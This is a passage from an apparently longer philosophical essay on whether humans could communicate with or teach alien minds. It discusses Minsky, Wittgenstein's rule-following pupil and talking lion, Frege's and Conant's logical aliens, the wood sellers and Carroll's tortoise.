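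He attributed this rigidity to the small number of simple rules. A few rules can have endless consequences, but there are too few short sets of rules to produce every slight variation on those consequences. So someone who wants arithmetic with one small change will usually find that no simple rules produce it.

### Where a lesson could start

If Minsky is right, an alien pupil would know some things before the first lesson, and a human teacher could begin with those. Suppose the teacher sends two pulses, a squeak, two pulses, a buzz and then four pulses, followed by more sums in the same form. A pupil that already knew how to add would only have to work out that the squeak means "plus" and the buzz means "equals". It could then complete a sum it had never received, which would show that it had been taught and not merely trained.

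Sparseness might also help with Quine's rabbit problem. Minsky thought it unlikely that two people could mean different things by "green" and never find out, because one meaning would probably be vastly more complicated and both people would have settled on the simpler one. By the same reasoning, an alien that divides the world into objects should think of rabbits well before it thinks of undetached rabbit parts. This assumes that the same ideas are simple for both minds, which is open to doubt because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in.

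Minsky limited his case by assuming that the aliens would want to cooperate and accepting that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. He guessed that further islands included usefulness, simple programs and some basic facts about biology. These might be enough to arrange some trade, and he thought they would support Lincos, a language the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed for teaching aliens from arithmetic upwards. But he expected obstacles even here, and warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us because complex machinery in the brain controls it, and some aliens might find it astonishing.

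He also thought his arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental development, when beings still care about survival and controlling their surroundings. The concerns of far more advanced minds might be unintelligible to us, but he hoped we could still talk to them about how they keep track of space and time.

### How much of this is human bias?

The cognitive scientist Louis Narens, in *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, is more sceptical that arithmetic is universal. He asks which concepts we could expect to share with any civilisation that can exchange interstellar messages and put objects into space. Such guesses may reflect the biases of one culture or of the whole human species, and he doubts that anyone can avoid this completely, since the methods of science are themselves human. The arguments he knew for the necessity of arithmetic seemed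 to him to amount to "I can't imagine how it could be otherwise".

He therefore described a mind that might not reach the same simple ideas. Its mathematics concerns the real numbers, which measure continuous quantities such as length. It can add, multiply and compare them, and it has symbols for 0 and 1 and for "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "equals". It can write 2 as 1 + 1 and 3 as 1 + 1 + 1, and prove that 2 × 3 = 6. But it cannot express the general idea of a whole number.

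The proof relies on two results. Alfred Tarski showed that a certain set of axioms settles every statement in this language as true or false. Work by Kurt Gödel and Raphael Robinson implies that no such axioms could settle every statement about the whole numbers, even in a small fragment of arithmetic. If the language could define the whole numbers, Tarski's axioms would settle every statement about them, contradicting the second result.

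A mind of this kind could do all the sums an engineer needs without having the concept of a prime number. Narens concludes that we should be wary of using primes as common ground with aliens. He notes that humans easily get from his system to the whole numbers by noticing the pattern in "1", "1 + 1", "1 + 1 + 1" and so on. But he thinks this depends on an ability to reflect on our own sentences. Aliens might not have this ability, which may have evolved in humans because it helped adults learn foreign languages.

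This refutes the argument that arithmetic is universal because it is useful. It applies only partly to Minsky's argument, because he claimed that counting is easy to find, and Narens says that better arguments about what is likely to evolve would greatly reduce his own suspicion. Minsky also expected alien minds to be able to reflect, because he thought that general intelligence requires a mind to be able to treat its own thoughts as things.

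A harder problem for Minsky is that a mind may contain a process without having the matching concept. Narens points out that human perception follows grammar-like rules that people are unaware of. An alien's visual system could likewise use a counting process, but this would not prepare the alien to learn arithmetic any more than having retinas prepares us to learn how they work.

Narens does not reject cognitive universals altogether, and thinks geometry is a better candidate. To build equipment, a civilisation has to move parts without changing their shape. Mathematicians since Hermann von Helmholtz have shown that this kind of free movement is possible only in a few kinds of space, including familiar Euclidean space. A sphere can then be defined without reference to how it looks, as all the positions a point can reach when the space rotates about another, fixed point, so an alien with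 no eyes could grasp the idea. Narens adds that animals benefit from recognising an object after it has moved, so evolution should favour minds that can work out the effects of such movements. He thinks minds converge because they face the same tasks, and that simple programs have little to do with it.

Both his argument and Minsky's are strongest for aliens that build things. Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, considers the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea that two scientific traditions can have such different concepts and standards that no neutral method can settle their disputes. For instance, "mass" means different things in Newton's physics and Einstein's. If this can happen between human scientists, it could certainly happen between humans and aliens. Lemarchand replies that anyone searching for signals need only consider aliens similar enough to us to build radio or laser transmitters.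 That is reasonable for astronomers, but he also says that some extraterrestrials might live where survival requires neither science nor technology. Such beings could still be sapient, and we could not infer what they know from an argument about aliens that build transmitters.

### Computation without common purposes

Wolfram's survey of simple programs led him to a view of alien minds very different from Minsky's. He holds that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), he imagines a spacecraft that reaches a planet covered in swirling patterns. The spacecraft sends down a probe, the pattern changes slightly, the spacecraft sends another, and soon a kind of conversation begins. Wolfram is willing to call the swirls an alien intelligence, and the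 weather on Earth too. In his view, we can't understand them because their computations have no obvious connection with anything we would call a purpose.

Minsky had already answered Wolfram's view. He wrote that if we can't say how something's intelligence is similar to ours, it makes no sense to call it intelligent. He seems to be right, since a storm does not act for reasons, and our failure to converse with one tells us little about sapient aliens. Wolfram's view does make it harder to recognise a mind from a distance. He points out that many systems with no apparent intelligence can generate the prime numbers, so a signal made of primes would not prove that anyone had sent it.

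Wolfram also thinks that history determines which ideas a civilisation finds. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2016), he gives the example of binary numbers, which now seem simple and fundamental, although the sixteenth-century algebraist François Viète probably would have known nothing about them. But Viète already knew ordinary arithmetic, so he could surely have learned binary in an afternoon. The example shows that two civilisations may know different things when they meet, but not that either would struggle to teach the other. Wolfram allows that some "robust concepts" survive translation between minds that work differently. He suggests that the idea of excitement might carry over to dogs, though it is not clear what it would mean for the weather.

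The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2021) gives a reason why shared concepts might not be enough to understand aliens. He argues that we work out what someone means by constructing a rationale for their behaviour, which requires both parties to have similar compulsions and experiences, so that they would tend to do similar things for similar reasons. Without these, a human might be unable to notice or understand an alien's reasons. For example, we could recognise a signal as the first ten multiples of seven and still not know whether it was a greeting or a price list.

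Minsky could say that scarcity gives all evolved creatures some of the same compulsions. This might help us recognise an alien price list, but it probably wouldn't help us recognise an alien prayer.

Bennett also argues that the more a sender compresses a signal, the more it looks like random noise. Very capable aliens might therefore already be broadcasting without our noticing. He applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence, which would tend to compress its picture of the world to predict better, and so become harder to understand. To communicate with such a system and control it, we might have to give it human-like compulsions and experiences and deliberately impair its cognition. Compression is a serious difficulty for an eavesdropper but less so for a pupil, because a teacher who wants to be understood will repeat things and spell them out.

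### Convergence for similar brains

The novelist Scott Bakker expects aliens to share some of our mistakes. According to a summary of his Blind Brain Theory on the philosophy of mind blog Conscious Entities (2015), we get very little information about the world or ourselves, and never notice how much is missing. Our minds did not evolve to examine themselves. When we use their rough shortcuts to do so, the resulting errors look to us like real features of the mind. Bakker thinks evolution would leave aliens in the same position.

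If so, alien philosophers might puzzle over consciousness much as human ones do. The two sides could then discuss consciousness, which Minsky's islands don't include. Even if both had the same mistaken picture of the mind, each could use it to explain its beliefs and choices to the other.

Bakker's argument applies only to aliens whose cognitive biology is similar to ours. A machine that could fully inspect its own workings might have none of these illusions, and so might make little sense of human talk about the inner life.

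## The view that teaching depends on shared responses

Minsky's alien pupil hears a few sums in squeaks and buzzes and then completes a new one correctly. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) asked why a pupil would go on as the teacher expects. In *Philosophical Investigations*, first published in 1953, Wittgenstein (2009) described teaching as depending on natural reactions that teacher and pupil already share. If he was right, an alien might reason as well as any human and still be unable to learn from a human teacher.

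### The pupil who adds 2

Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to write out the whole numbers. His teacher then gives him orders such as "+2", to which he should reply with 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. They practise with numbers up to 1000, and he gets everything right. When she asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

She tells him to look at what he is doing, and he doesn't understand. She says that he should have added two. He answers that he thought he was doing what she wanted, or he points to the series and says that he went on in the same way. He is sincere. The teacher's rule adds 2 to every number, but the pupil naturally takes the order to mean that he should add:

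- 2 to any number below 1000;
- 4 to any number from 1000 up to 2000;
- 6 to any number from 2000 up to 3000, and so on.

The two rules agree on all 500 steps from 0 to 1000, so no exercise in that range could have revealed the difference. Another pupil's answers might first differ from the teacher's at a million. However many exercises the teacher sets, infinitely many rules will fit all of them and then diverge.

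A pupil might also go wrong much earlier, copying 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. His teacher could try to break the habit, or accept it and teach the normal order as a variation on the pupil's. Either method might fail, and Wittgenstein remarks that the pupil's ability to learn may end here. He adds that he is not reporting from experience and only wants readers to admit that this could happen. The examples therefore don't show how common such pupils would be among humans or aliens.

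### Why more explanation may not help

The teacher could tell the pupil that each number must be the previous one plus 2, but he thinks that his numbers already follow this rule. She could say that "plus 2" means counting on two places, from 1000 to 1001 to 1002. He might then write 1002 and go on to 1006, because he took her to be correcting a single number. Telling him to do the same thing every time won't help, since they disagree about what counts as the same. All her explanations consist of signs that he has to apply to new cases, just as he had to apply "+2".

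She may protest that she meant 1002 all along. Wittgenstein agrees that in a sense she did, because if someone had asked her earlier what comes after 1000, she would have said 1002. But she was not thinking of that step when she gave the order, or of the step from 1866 to 1868, and nobody could think of infinitely many steps. She is also not keeping back any deeper knowledge that would settle the matter. If someone asks her why she writes 1002, she can cite the rule and the examples, but then she has no more reasons to give. Wittgenstein compares this to digging until the spade hits bedrock and turns, and says that he is then inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

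Wittgenstein denied that any answer is as good as any other just because some interpretation of the rule will fit it. If every action can be made to agree with a rule, every action can also be made to conflict with it, and then it means nothing to say that an action agrees with the rule. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which people show in what they do. A walker can follow a signpost without a second sign to explain it because she has learned to go the way it points and lives among people who regularly use signposts.

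Some interpreters think this makes correctness a matter of local habit. In her introduction to Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000), Alice Crary argues that they still assume we could step outside language and check whether anything supports it, an idea Wittgenstein wanted to get rid of. She thinks that once we give up that idea, we have as much right as before to call answers correct or incorrect. So 1004 is the wrong response to the teacher's order, even if nothing the teacher can say is certain to make the pupil see it.

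Wittgenstein describes how a teacher teaches a beginner words like "same" and "regular". She shows him things of the same colour or length, has him find others, and starts a row of dots for him to continue. She also lets him see when she is pleased, expects something or disapproves. The teaching works only if he takes a frown as discouragement and finds it natural to continue the row as she would. Wittgenstein compares the pupil who adds 4 to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back to the wrist, and nobody could correct such a person by pointing.

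Even a pupil who looks where the teacher points can misunderstand. If she points to two nuts and says "two", he may think "two" is a name for those nuts. She can say "this number is two", but only if he knows what a number is, and she can't explain every word with other words. Wittgenstein therefore thought that a child's first lessons in language are training, not explanation. On this view, teaching can begin only after training has worked, and training works only on a creature with suitable reactions. Davidson's child and father needed such reactions too, since they had to find the same situations similar before they could share a word for a cow.

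This is a serious problem for the claim that any mind that can reason can learn from a teacher. The pupil reasons correctly from the order as he understands it. He may also be willing to revise his beliefs when given reasons, but he does not see the teacher's corrections as reasons to change his rule.

Minsky could reply that the pupil's rule is more complicated than the teacher's, because it has to check how large each number is. This is a good reason to expect few such pupils in arithmetic, since evolved learners would tend to favour similar rules from the start. The argument is weaker for words like "rude" or "funny", because nobody can state a short rule for them. In a 1981 essay that Crary and Read reprint, the philosopher John McDowell considers an outsider who does not share the concerns behind a community's moral words. He doubts that such a person could always work out how its members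 would apply those words to new cases. Similarly, an alien could learn a list of a hundred rude remarks and still be unable to tell whether a new remark was rude.

### Forms of life

Wittgenstein called the background to all this a "form of life", meaning the shared activities and natural reactions within which words have meaning. He used the phrase only five times in the *Investigations* and never defined it. He wrote that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life, and that giving orders, asking questions and chatting belong to human natural history as much as walking and eating do.

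People who share a form of life can disagree about almost anything. Two carpenters may argue over the length of a table, but they use rulers the same way and usually get the same results. If their results varied at random, they would not be measuring, and there would be no length to argue about. Such practices also depend on physical surroundings. Shopkeepers price cheese by weight, which would be pointless if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no apparent reason.

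Wittgenstein also imagined an explorer in a country whose language is unknown to her. She has to decide which of the people's utterances are orders, and when someone is obeying or rebelling. He thought she would interpret the language by relying on behaviour that all humans share. The philosopher Richard Baron gives examples of such behaviour in *If a Lion Could Talk* (2006). People everywhere eat, have families, and give and receive advice, so any human language is likely to have ways of talking about these things. Lions eat and live in prides, but they probably don't give advice, and they may have activities that would be just as foreign to us. Baron applies the point to any rational beings whose way of life is very different from ours.

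### The talking lion

He was discussing Wittgenstein's most famous remark on the subject: "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." Wittgenstein was using the lion as an example of a strange creature, so his point doesn't depend on whether real lions are hard to understand, and some zoologists have objected that they are fairly easy to understand. Wittgenstein's interpreters disagree about what we would fail to understand.

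According to Hanjo Glock, if lions had a language of growls and roars, humans could never learn it, because lions live and behave so differently from us. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker go further, holding that no noise a lion made would count as speech. They would say that the talking lions of fairy tales are just people who look like lions.

Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, argues that Wittgenstein's remark is about the lion itself, which we would fail to understand even if we could follow its words. In a manuscript version, Wittgenstein adds that we might not understand someone even if he expressed everything that was within him. This person gets angry when we see no reason for it, and is unmoved by what excites us. Just before the lion remark in the published text, Wittgenstein describes visitors to a strange country who have mastered its language but still don't understand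 its people. Schroeder's own example is a male lion that takes over a pride and kills his predecessor's cubs. Hearing the lion announce that he was about to do this would hardly help us understand him.

The manuscripts make Schroeder's reading more likely. Schroeder also argues against Glock that Wittgenstein would not have called something a language if we could not learn it, but this is less convincing. The passage he cites is about people whose activities make sense but whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do, although their work still falls into confusion if someone gags them. Wittgenstein says that this is not regular enough to be a language, but the language of lions might be perfectly regular in ways that only lions notice.

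Wittgenstein comes closer to Schroeder's principle when he imagines a man tracing a line with one point of a pair of compasses while the other point draws a second line. The man keeps changing the gap between the points, apparently with great care, as if the first line determined what he did. Onlookers see no pattern and can't learn the method from him. Wittgenstein says only that "perhaps" we would deny that the man was following a rule.

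If Schroeder is right about the lion, we could predict what a creature does and translate what it says without fully understanding it. He illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". The customers can soon predict this, but it still makes no sense to them. Rational people can be hard to understand too. Wittgenstein wrote in 1948 that Europeans might feel they would never understand Englishwomen, who were presumably both rational and predictable. Schroeder concludes that to understand people in the fullest sense, we must be able to imagine acting as they do, which requires some agreement in tastes and moral attitudes. For instance, someone can know that a remark is a joke and still not see how anyone finds it funny.

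The argument from teaching does not have to establish this much. A human could learn when an alien takes offence, and how to apologise, without ever feeling offended in the same way. But to grasp the alien's concept of an insult, the human must be able to apply it to new cases, and someone who never feels the offence may have to ask about each one.

### Understanding without a guarantee

José Medina (2003), in *On being "Other-minded"*, uses Wittgenstein to attack Davidson's claim that we could interpret any mind we could recognise. Medina asks whether there could be beings whose actions and utterances are unintelligible to us. He calls them logical aliens, though the term usually means beings that think but reject the basic laws of our logic. Philosophers who follow Davidson rule out unintelligible beings in advance, by reflecting on what interpretation requires. Medina thinks this rests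 on "cognitivist and objectivist biases". Roughly, he thinks these philosophers give too much weight to shared beliefs and a shared world of objects, and too little to what people do with one another.

In Medina's alternative account, intelligibility depends on action and social context. Suppose an alien dips its front half whenever someone enters the room. Davidson's interpreter would look for a sentence that the alien holds true on those occasions. On an account like Medina's, the interpreter would do better to learn when a dip is called for, try one, and see how the alien responds. If the interpreter and the alien share no such custom, they may have to create one. Reason alone doesn't guarantee that they will succeed, but Medina's account also sets no limit in advance on what could become intelligible to us, so it doesn't support certainty that they will fail.

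This seems a better description of how strangers get to know each other, but it makes it hard to tell whether the humans and the aliens are permanently unintelligible to each other or just need more time together.

D. Ellis (2024), in *If an alien could talk, could we understand it?*, finds reasons for both optimism and pessimism in Wittgenstein. (This is a different Ellis from the critic of Davidson.) Ellis concludes, optimistically, that an alien's language would not be logically closed to humans, nor ours to aliens. This fits the traditional reading of Wittgenstein's early book, the *Tractatus*, in which every language that can describe the world shares the world's logical form. Ellis's pessimistic conclusion is that human and alien forms of life may differ so much that the two sides never develop enough in common to understand each other. Ellis's guiding principle, "whereof our forms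 of life differ, thereof we cannot understand one another", echoes the last line of the *Tractatus*. Ellis thinks the two sides will need a lot of luck unless evolution or a similar process has made their forms of life alike.

The principle is too strict if it means that we can understand only what we do ourselves. People who have never fasted can understand why others fast, because they know what hunger and self-denial are. The principle is more plausible if it allows us to understand a practice through related experience. It then predicts that understanding will vary by subject, so a human and an alien might talk easily about bridges but find each other's weddings baffling.

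### Grace and Rocky

In Andy Weir's novel *Project Hail Mary* (2021), a human science teacher and an alien engineer become fluent in each other's languages. Ryland Grace and the alien he calls Rocky meet in a distant solar system, where both are looking for a way to stop a microbe that is draining energy from their home stars. Rocky perceives the world by sound rather than light, and his speech sounds to Grace like musical notes. Grace uses a computer to record the notes and build a dictionary.

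Baron returned to the talking lion in *If an alien could talk* (2026) and used the novel to ask how such a conversation could begin. He thinks that Davidson's principle of charity would have been little help if Grace and Rocky had started with general conversation, because Grace would have had no idea what truths to expect from someone with such a different life. They succeed because they start with physics, chemistry and engineering, which are full of truths that Grace already knows. The novel gives them several advantages, some of which matter more than others:

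- *Science.* Rocky has never heard of relativity and his people have no computers, so his science resembles an earlier stage of ours. Baron thinks that they could manage with less in common. If their theories didn't match, they could compare experimental procedures and results, or simply ways of getting things done. Two builders can agree that a chain needs to be stronger without agreeing about what a force is.
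- *A danger.* Both home worlds depend on the mission, and each character would die in the other's atmosphere. This gives them urgent things to talk about. Two explorers who were perfectly safe could learn the same lessons more slowly, as long as they had some other reason to stay.
- *A task.* They have to build a chain that will lower a collecting device into a planet's atmosphere. The chain will hold or break whatever either of them believes, so it tests whether they have understood each other. Some other task would do just as well. With no task at all they could still name objects, but a misunderstanding might go unnoticed for years.
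- *Willingness.* Each repeats himself, watches for mistakes and assumes that the other is trying to help. Without this, one of them might still work out some of the other's language by eavesdropping, but there would be no teaching.

The linguist Dr Birner also stressed willingness in an Ars Technica interview about the novel, quoted in Slashdot's *Would It Even Be Possible to Communicate with an Alien?*. She thought the language learning would probably work, but only with some extremely unlikely coincidences. The alien would need similar emotional drives, a similar idea of friendship, some notion of cooperation and a morality that values individual lives. One reader replied that the two sides need only understand each other's values, not share them. That seems right for trade or joint repairs, but Grace trusts Rocky with his life, and for that he has to know that Rocky cares whether he lives.

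The novel also takes for granted that Grace and Rocky continue from examples in the same way. Suppose Grace asks for more links like the first one. After a thousand links, Rocky starts making them twice as long, and he sincerely believes they are the same as the earlier ones. If misunderstandings like this kept happening, the lessons would fail, even with the science, the danger, the task and the willingness in place.

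A defender of the argument from teaching could answer that shared tasks and physical surroundings will produce enough shared responses. The long links won't fit the winch, and a species that could not keep lengths constant would never have built a spaceship. This reply is strong for engineering. However, the jammed winch shows only that something has gone wrong. Rocky might blame the winch, or shorten that one link and carry on as before. To correct his rule, he must see the failure as a reason to change it in the way Grace would. Engineers who often failed to do this would not last long, so it is reasonable to expect spacefaring aliens to correct a rule about chains as Grace would.

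There is no such test for sadness or sarcasm, but Rocky comes to grasp both. Baron's explanation begins with desire and discomfort, which he assumes any such alien would have in some form. A robot vacuum cleaner also pursues a goal and avoids obstacles, but Grace and Rocky are aware that their goals are their own, that they ought to act on them and that they could choose not to. Baron thinks this is enough to match some human concepts with alien ones. The matches would be rougher than the one between "happiness" and the French "bonheur", but good enough to keep a conversation going, with occasional misunderstandings.

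This explains how Grace could learn that Rocky wants or dislikes something. It doesn't explain why Rocky would recognise the next sarcastic remark, because two creatures can both have desires and still be amused or hurt by completely different things. Grace and Rocky are similar enough in the novel because Weir wrote them that way.

### Second nature

Baron also mentions the possibility of going native. A human who settled permanently among aliens might gradually adopt their expectations and ways of seeing things, and eventually no longer need to match alien concepts with human ones.

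McDowell's work supports the idea that people can acquire responses in this way. In *Mind and World* (1994), he argued that upbringing gives human beings a second nature, an idea he took from Aristotle, who thought that people become good by growing up with the right habits. A small child doesn't see a promise as a reason to do anything, but she comes to see it as one, without having to work it out, as she grows up among people who keep promises and complain about broken ones. McDowell thought that people come to respond to reasons of every kind in much this way, including reasons for belief. So many of the responses that a lesson depends on may come from earlier lessons rather than being inborn.

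This makes Wittgenstein's view less discouraging, because a teacher whose alien pupil reacts in the wrong way can go back a step and try to cultivate the missing reaction. But upbringing has to start from something, and McDowell himself held that second nature develops abilities that a normal human organism already has. Human babies look where others look and mind when others are displeased, and adults rely on this long before they can explain anything to them. The pupil who writes 1004 may have been brought up very well and still lack the natural responses that upbringing builds on.

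Most aliens we might meet would also have grown up already, with a second nature of their own. A human who had been brought up in both ways of life could perhaps act as interpreter, but she would still have to explain the aliens to people who had only a human upbringing. Starting with the young might offer the best chance, but nobody knows whether a human baby could learn to care about promises from adults who had no faces.

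## Could a mind reason by rules we cannot accept?

The pupil who wrote 1004 reasoned well enough from an order he had misunderstood. A more alien mind might understand our premises perfectly and still draw conclusions that are invalid in our logic. If such minds are possible, there may be more than one kind of reason. Two sapient beings could then both be able to reason, yet have no argument that both recognized as an argument.

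### Frege's logical aliens

The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) imagined minds that reason by rules we cannot accept in the preface to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He was arguing against the belief that the laws of logic describe how people think, as the laws of motion describe how planets move. *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant, 1991) recounts how Frege applied this belief to the law that every object is identical with itself. The law would have to mean that people in 1893 were unable to regard an object as different from itself, but it mentions neither people nor dates. Frege insisted that being true is different from being taken to be true, even by everybody.

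Frege then imagined meeting beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours. Someone who thought logic was a branch of psychology could say only that the beings' laws held for them and ours for us. Frege wanted to know whose laws were right, and said he would call their condition "a hitherto unknown type of madness". Philosophers now call such beings logical aliens.

Frege's preface leaves it unclear whether logical aliens could exist. In an essay in Crary and Read's collection, David Cerbone finds two incompatible ideas in it. The first is that the laws of logic are rules for how we ought to think. On this view logical aliens could exist and would be wrong, and Frege does say that we can suppose there are beings who reject the law of identity. The second is that two opinions can conflict only within logic, so a being that rejected logic altogether would have no opinions, right or wrong.

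The choice between these ideas matters for teaching because aliens that thought but always reasoned wrongly would have minds, yet might be impossible to teach. Unlike beings that did not think at all, they would be a counterexample to the four-step argument.

### Conant's argument

Descartes believed that God could have made contradictions true, although human minds cannot understand how. He wrote that we can touch such a truth in thought without grasping it, as we can touch a mountain but not put our arms around it. Conant thinks there is no such truth for us to touch in thought.

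His main argument develops Frege's second idea. Suppose we hold up a stone and say that it is identical with itself, and the alien makes a sound that our linguist translates as "No, it isn't". Either the two statements conflict or they don't:

- If they conflict, the alien means to deny what we said. A denial cannot be true together with what it denies, so the linguist has credited the alien with some of the logic it is supposed to lack.
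- If they don't conflict, the alien has only made a different noise. Two cows with different moos are not disagreeing, and the noise gives us no reason to believe that the alien thinks.

Neither case is an example of a thinker that rejects our logic as a whole. Saying that each side is right by its own standards does not help, because that is itself a theory about both sides. If logic is only human psychology, someone who calls this theory true can mean only that people like him can't help believing it.

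Conant's answer to whether there could be a logical alien is neither yes nor no, as Strandberg (2021) puts it in a review of *The Logical Alien*. Conant does not conclude that logical aliens are impossible, because he thinks we can rule something out only if we understand what we are ruling out. In his view, the phrase "illogical thought" does not yet describe anything. He compares Frege's thought experiment to an onion. Someone who peels off all its layers finds no deep truth about the limits of thought at the centre, and learns only that he had not been imagining what he thought he was imagining.

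### Conant's critics

The book under review, edited by Sofia Miguens (2020), reprints Conant's article with eight critical essays and about 700 pages of his replies. Some of the critics dispute his history, including A. W. Moore on Descartes and Sullivan (2020), in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, on Frege's view of logical necessity. But the argument about the stone could be sound even if Conant is wrong about what Descartes and Frege believed.

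Another contributor, Barry Stroud, worried that Conant's argument proves too much. Spinelli, in the review *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, makes a similar point using proof by contradiction. To prove that there is no greatest prime number, we can suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so it must have a prime factor we left out, which contradicts the supposition. If an impossible supposition were nonsense, its denial would be nonsense too, and the proof would establish nothing. But the claim that there is no greatest prime obviously makes sense.

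Spinelli prefers the view of the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who distinguished nonsense from absurdity. "Round square" is absurd but, unlike the nonsense phrase "but or home", it has a meaning, which we understand well enough to explain why there are no round squares. The phrase "logical alien" could be meaningful in the same way. This seems more plausible than Conant's view, but it hardly changes the prospects for understanding aliens, since on this view a logical alien would be as impossible as a round square.

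The existence of rival logics on Earth is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that reason requires every law of our logic. Spinelli's example is intuitionist logic, whose supporters do not accept that every statement is either true or false. They accept "P or not P" only when they have a way to prove one or the other, so they reject some proofs that satisfy most mathematicians. For example, can an irrational number raised to an irrational power give a rational number? Consider √2 to the power of √2:

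- If this number is rational, it is an example.
- If it is irrational, raising it to the power of √2 gives 2, which is rational, so that is an example.

Most mathematicians would say an example must exist, whichever case is true. An intuitionist objects that the proof doesn't provide one.

Nobody thinks intuitionists are mad. They and classical logicians can say exactly which step they disagree about because they agree on so much else, including the law that no statement is both true and false. They can even translate some of each other's results. In the simplest part of logic, a statement has a classical proof exactly when its double negation ("it is not the case that not P") has an intuitionist one. So we might still be able to reason with an alien that rejected a law most humans accept. Conant's argument is much stronger against a being that shared none of our logic.

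The philosopher Hilary Putnam once suggested that any rational being must at least accept that *not every* statement is both true and false. This is a weak requirement, since someone could meet it and still believe a few contradictions. A pupil that rejected even this would be hard to teach, because it would also accept the opposite of whatever it learned. Conant reports that Putnam later changed his mind and came to think that we can't make clear sense of asking whether such a principle could be revised.

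Wannberg, in her review of *The Logical Alien*, regrets that the book never tests its claims on real people who are hard to understand. She suggests looking at scientific revolutions, clashes between world views and the delusions of psychiatric patients. Such cases might show how much of our logic a person can lack and still make sense to others, though they couldn't reveal a thinker who shares no logic with us, for the reason Conant gives.

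### The wood sellers

Wittgenstein also complained that Frege had announced a new kind of insanity without saying what it would really be like. Tripodi (2013), in *Wittgenstein*, lists many of the cases that Wittgenstein invented himself, including people whose numbers go up only to 5, people who measure with elastic rulers, and people who do the same calculation every day but draw a different conclusion each time.

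In the best-known case, people pile timber to varying heights and price it only by the area of ground it covers. They explain that if you buy more timber, you must of course pay more. Suppose one pile covers two square metres and is two metres high. If someone spreads the same logs over four square metres, in a pile one metre high, the price doubles.

Wittgenstein imagines trying to correct the wood sellers by rearranging a "small" pile into a "big" one in front of them. This might convince them, in which case they had merely overlooked something. But they might reply, "Yes, now it's a *lot* of wood and costs more." He says we would then presumably conclude that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a quite different system of payment.

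The wood sellers' reasoning at first seems different from ours but easy to follow. According to Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, Stroud argued in an earlier article that the wood sellers become less intelligible the more we read our own concepts into what they say and do.

We can see this by asking the wood sellers about other parts of their lives. If a builder has just enough timber for a roof and his son stacks it neatly, does he now have too little? Could a merchant get rich by buying tall piles and knocking them over? If the wood sellers answer as we would, they know how much wood there is and just have an odd way of charging for it, like a landlord who charges by floor area regardless of ceiling height. But if they insist that the builder can no longer make his roof, it becomes unclear what they mean by "enough", "timber" or "roof". Either way, we haven't found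 people who reason clearly by a rival logic.

Cerbone thinks the story misleads us partly because the wood sellers seem to speak our language, so he retells it with a foreign word. The people call a pile "plonk wood" when it covers more ground, and pay more pieces of silver for it. They may also say "plonk silver" when there are more pieces. An interpreter who took "plonk" to mean "more" would think they were making a mistake about quantity. But if it means "more valuable", they may simply prefer their wood spread out, perhaps because they think it looks nicer. Cerbone concludes that we can't accuse people of measuring wrongly until we know that they are measuring.

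Stroud used the wood sellers to defend a position between Frege's and the conventionalist's. On Frege's view they would be insane. A conventionalist would say that their ways of counting and inferring are an alternative anyone could have adopted. Michael Dummett had read Wittgenstein as an extreme conventionalist, for whom nothing forces anyone to draw a particular conclusion. *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity* considers Stroud's reading closer to the truth, but faults it for ignoring the role Wittgenstein gave to decisions. Canfield (1975) called Stroud's article one of the most illuminating on the subject, although Riegelnik counts Canfield as a critic of Stroud's verdict on the wood sellers.

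Tripodi doubts that Wittgenstein invented all these people just to expose an illusion of thought, as Conant's approach would suggest. One example would have been enough for that. The variety is useful because some cases are much easier to understand than others. People whose numbers go up only to 5 might quickly learn to count to 6. It is much harder to see how anyone could teach people who treat yesterday's conclusion as a reason to draw a different one today.

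### Carroll's tortoise

A pupil might also agree with everything the teacher says and still not draw the conclusion. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics as well as writing the *Alice* books, imagines a conversation about a step in Euclid's geometry:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third line.
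- (Z) Those two sides are equal to one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, Achilles writes it in his notebook, and the Tortoise still does not accept Z. So Achilles asks him to grant D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too. Months later Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise tells him that there are several million more to come.

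Achilles's mistake is to give the Tortoise the rule as one more thing to believe. The Tortoise already has plenty of beliefs, but he won't move from them to a conclusion. Adding the rule to his beliefs doesn't help, because using it requires another move of the same kind. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something". A teacher therefore can't give a pupil the ability to infer just by stating rules, since the pupil would need that ability to apply them.

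A pupil that can already make some inferences can learn others. Suppose a child knows that if it rains, the match is off. When she sees rain, she concludes there will be no match. One day the match is on, and her teacher asks whether it could be raining. She works out that if it were raining, the match would be off. But the match is on, so it can't be raining. She has used a kind of inference she could already make to learn one that may be new to her. If a creature made no inferences, a teacher could only try to train it, and the result would depend on how it naturally reacted.

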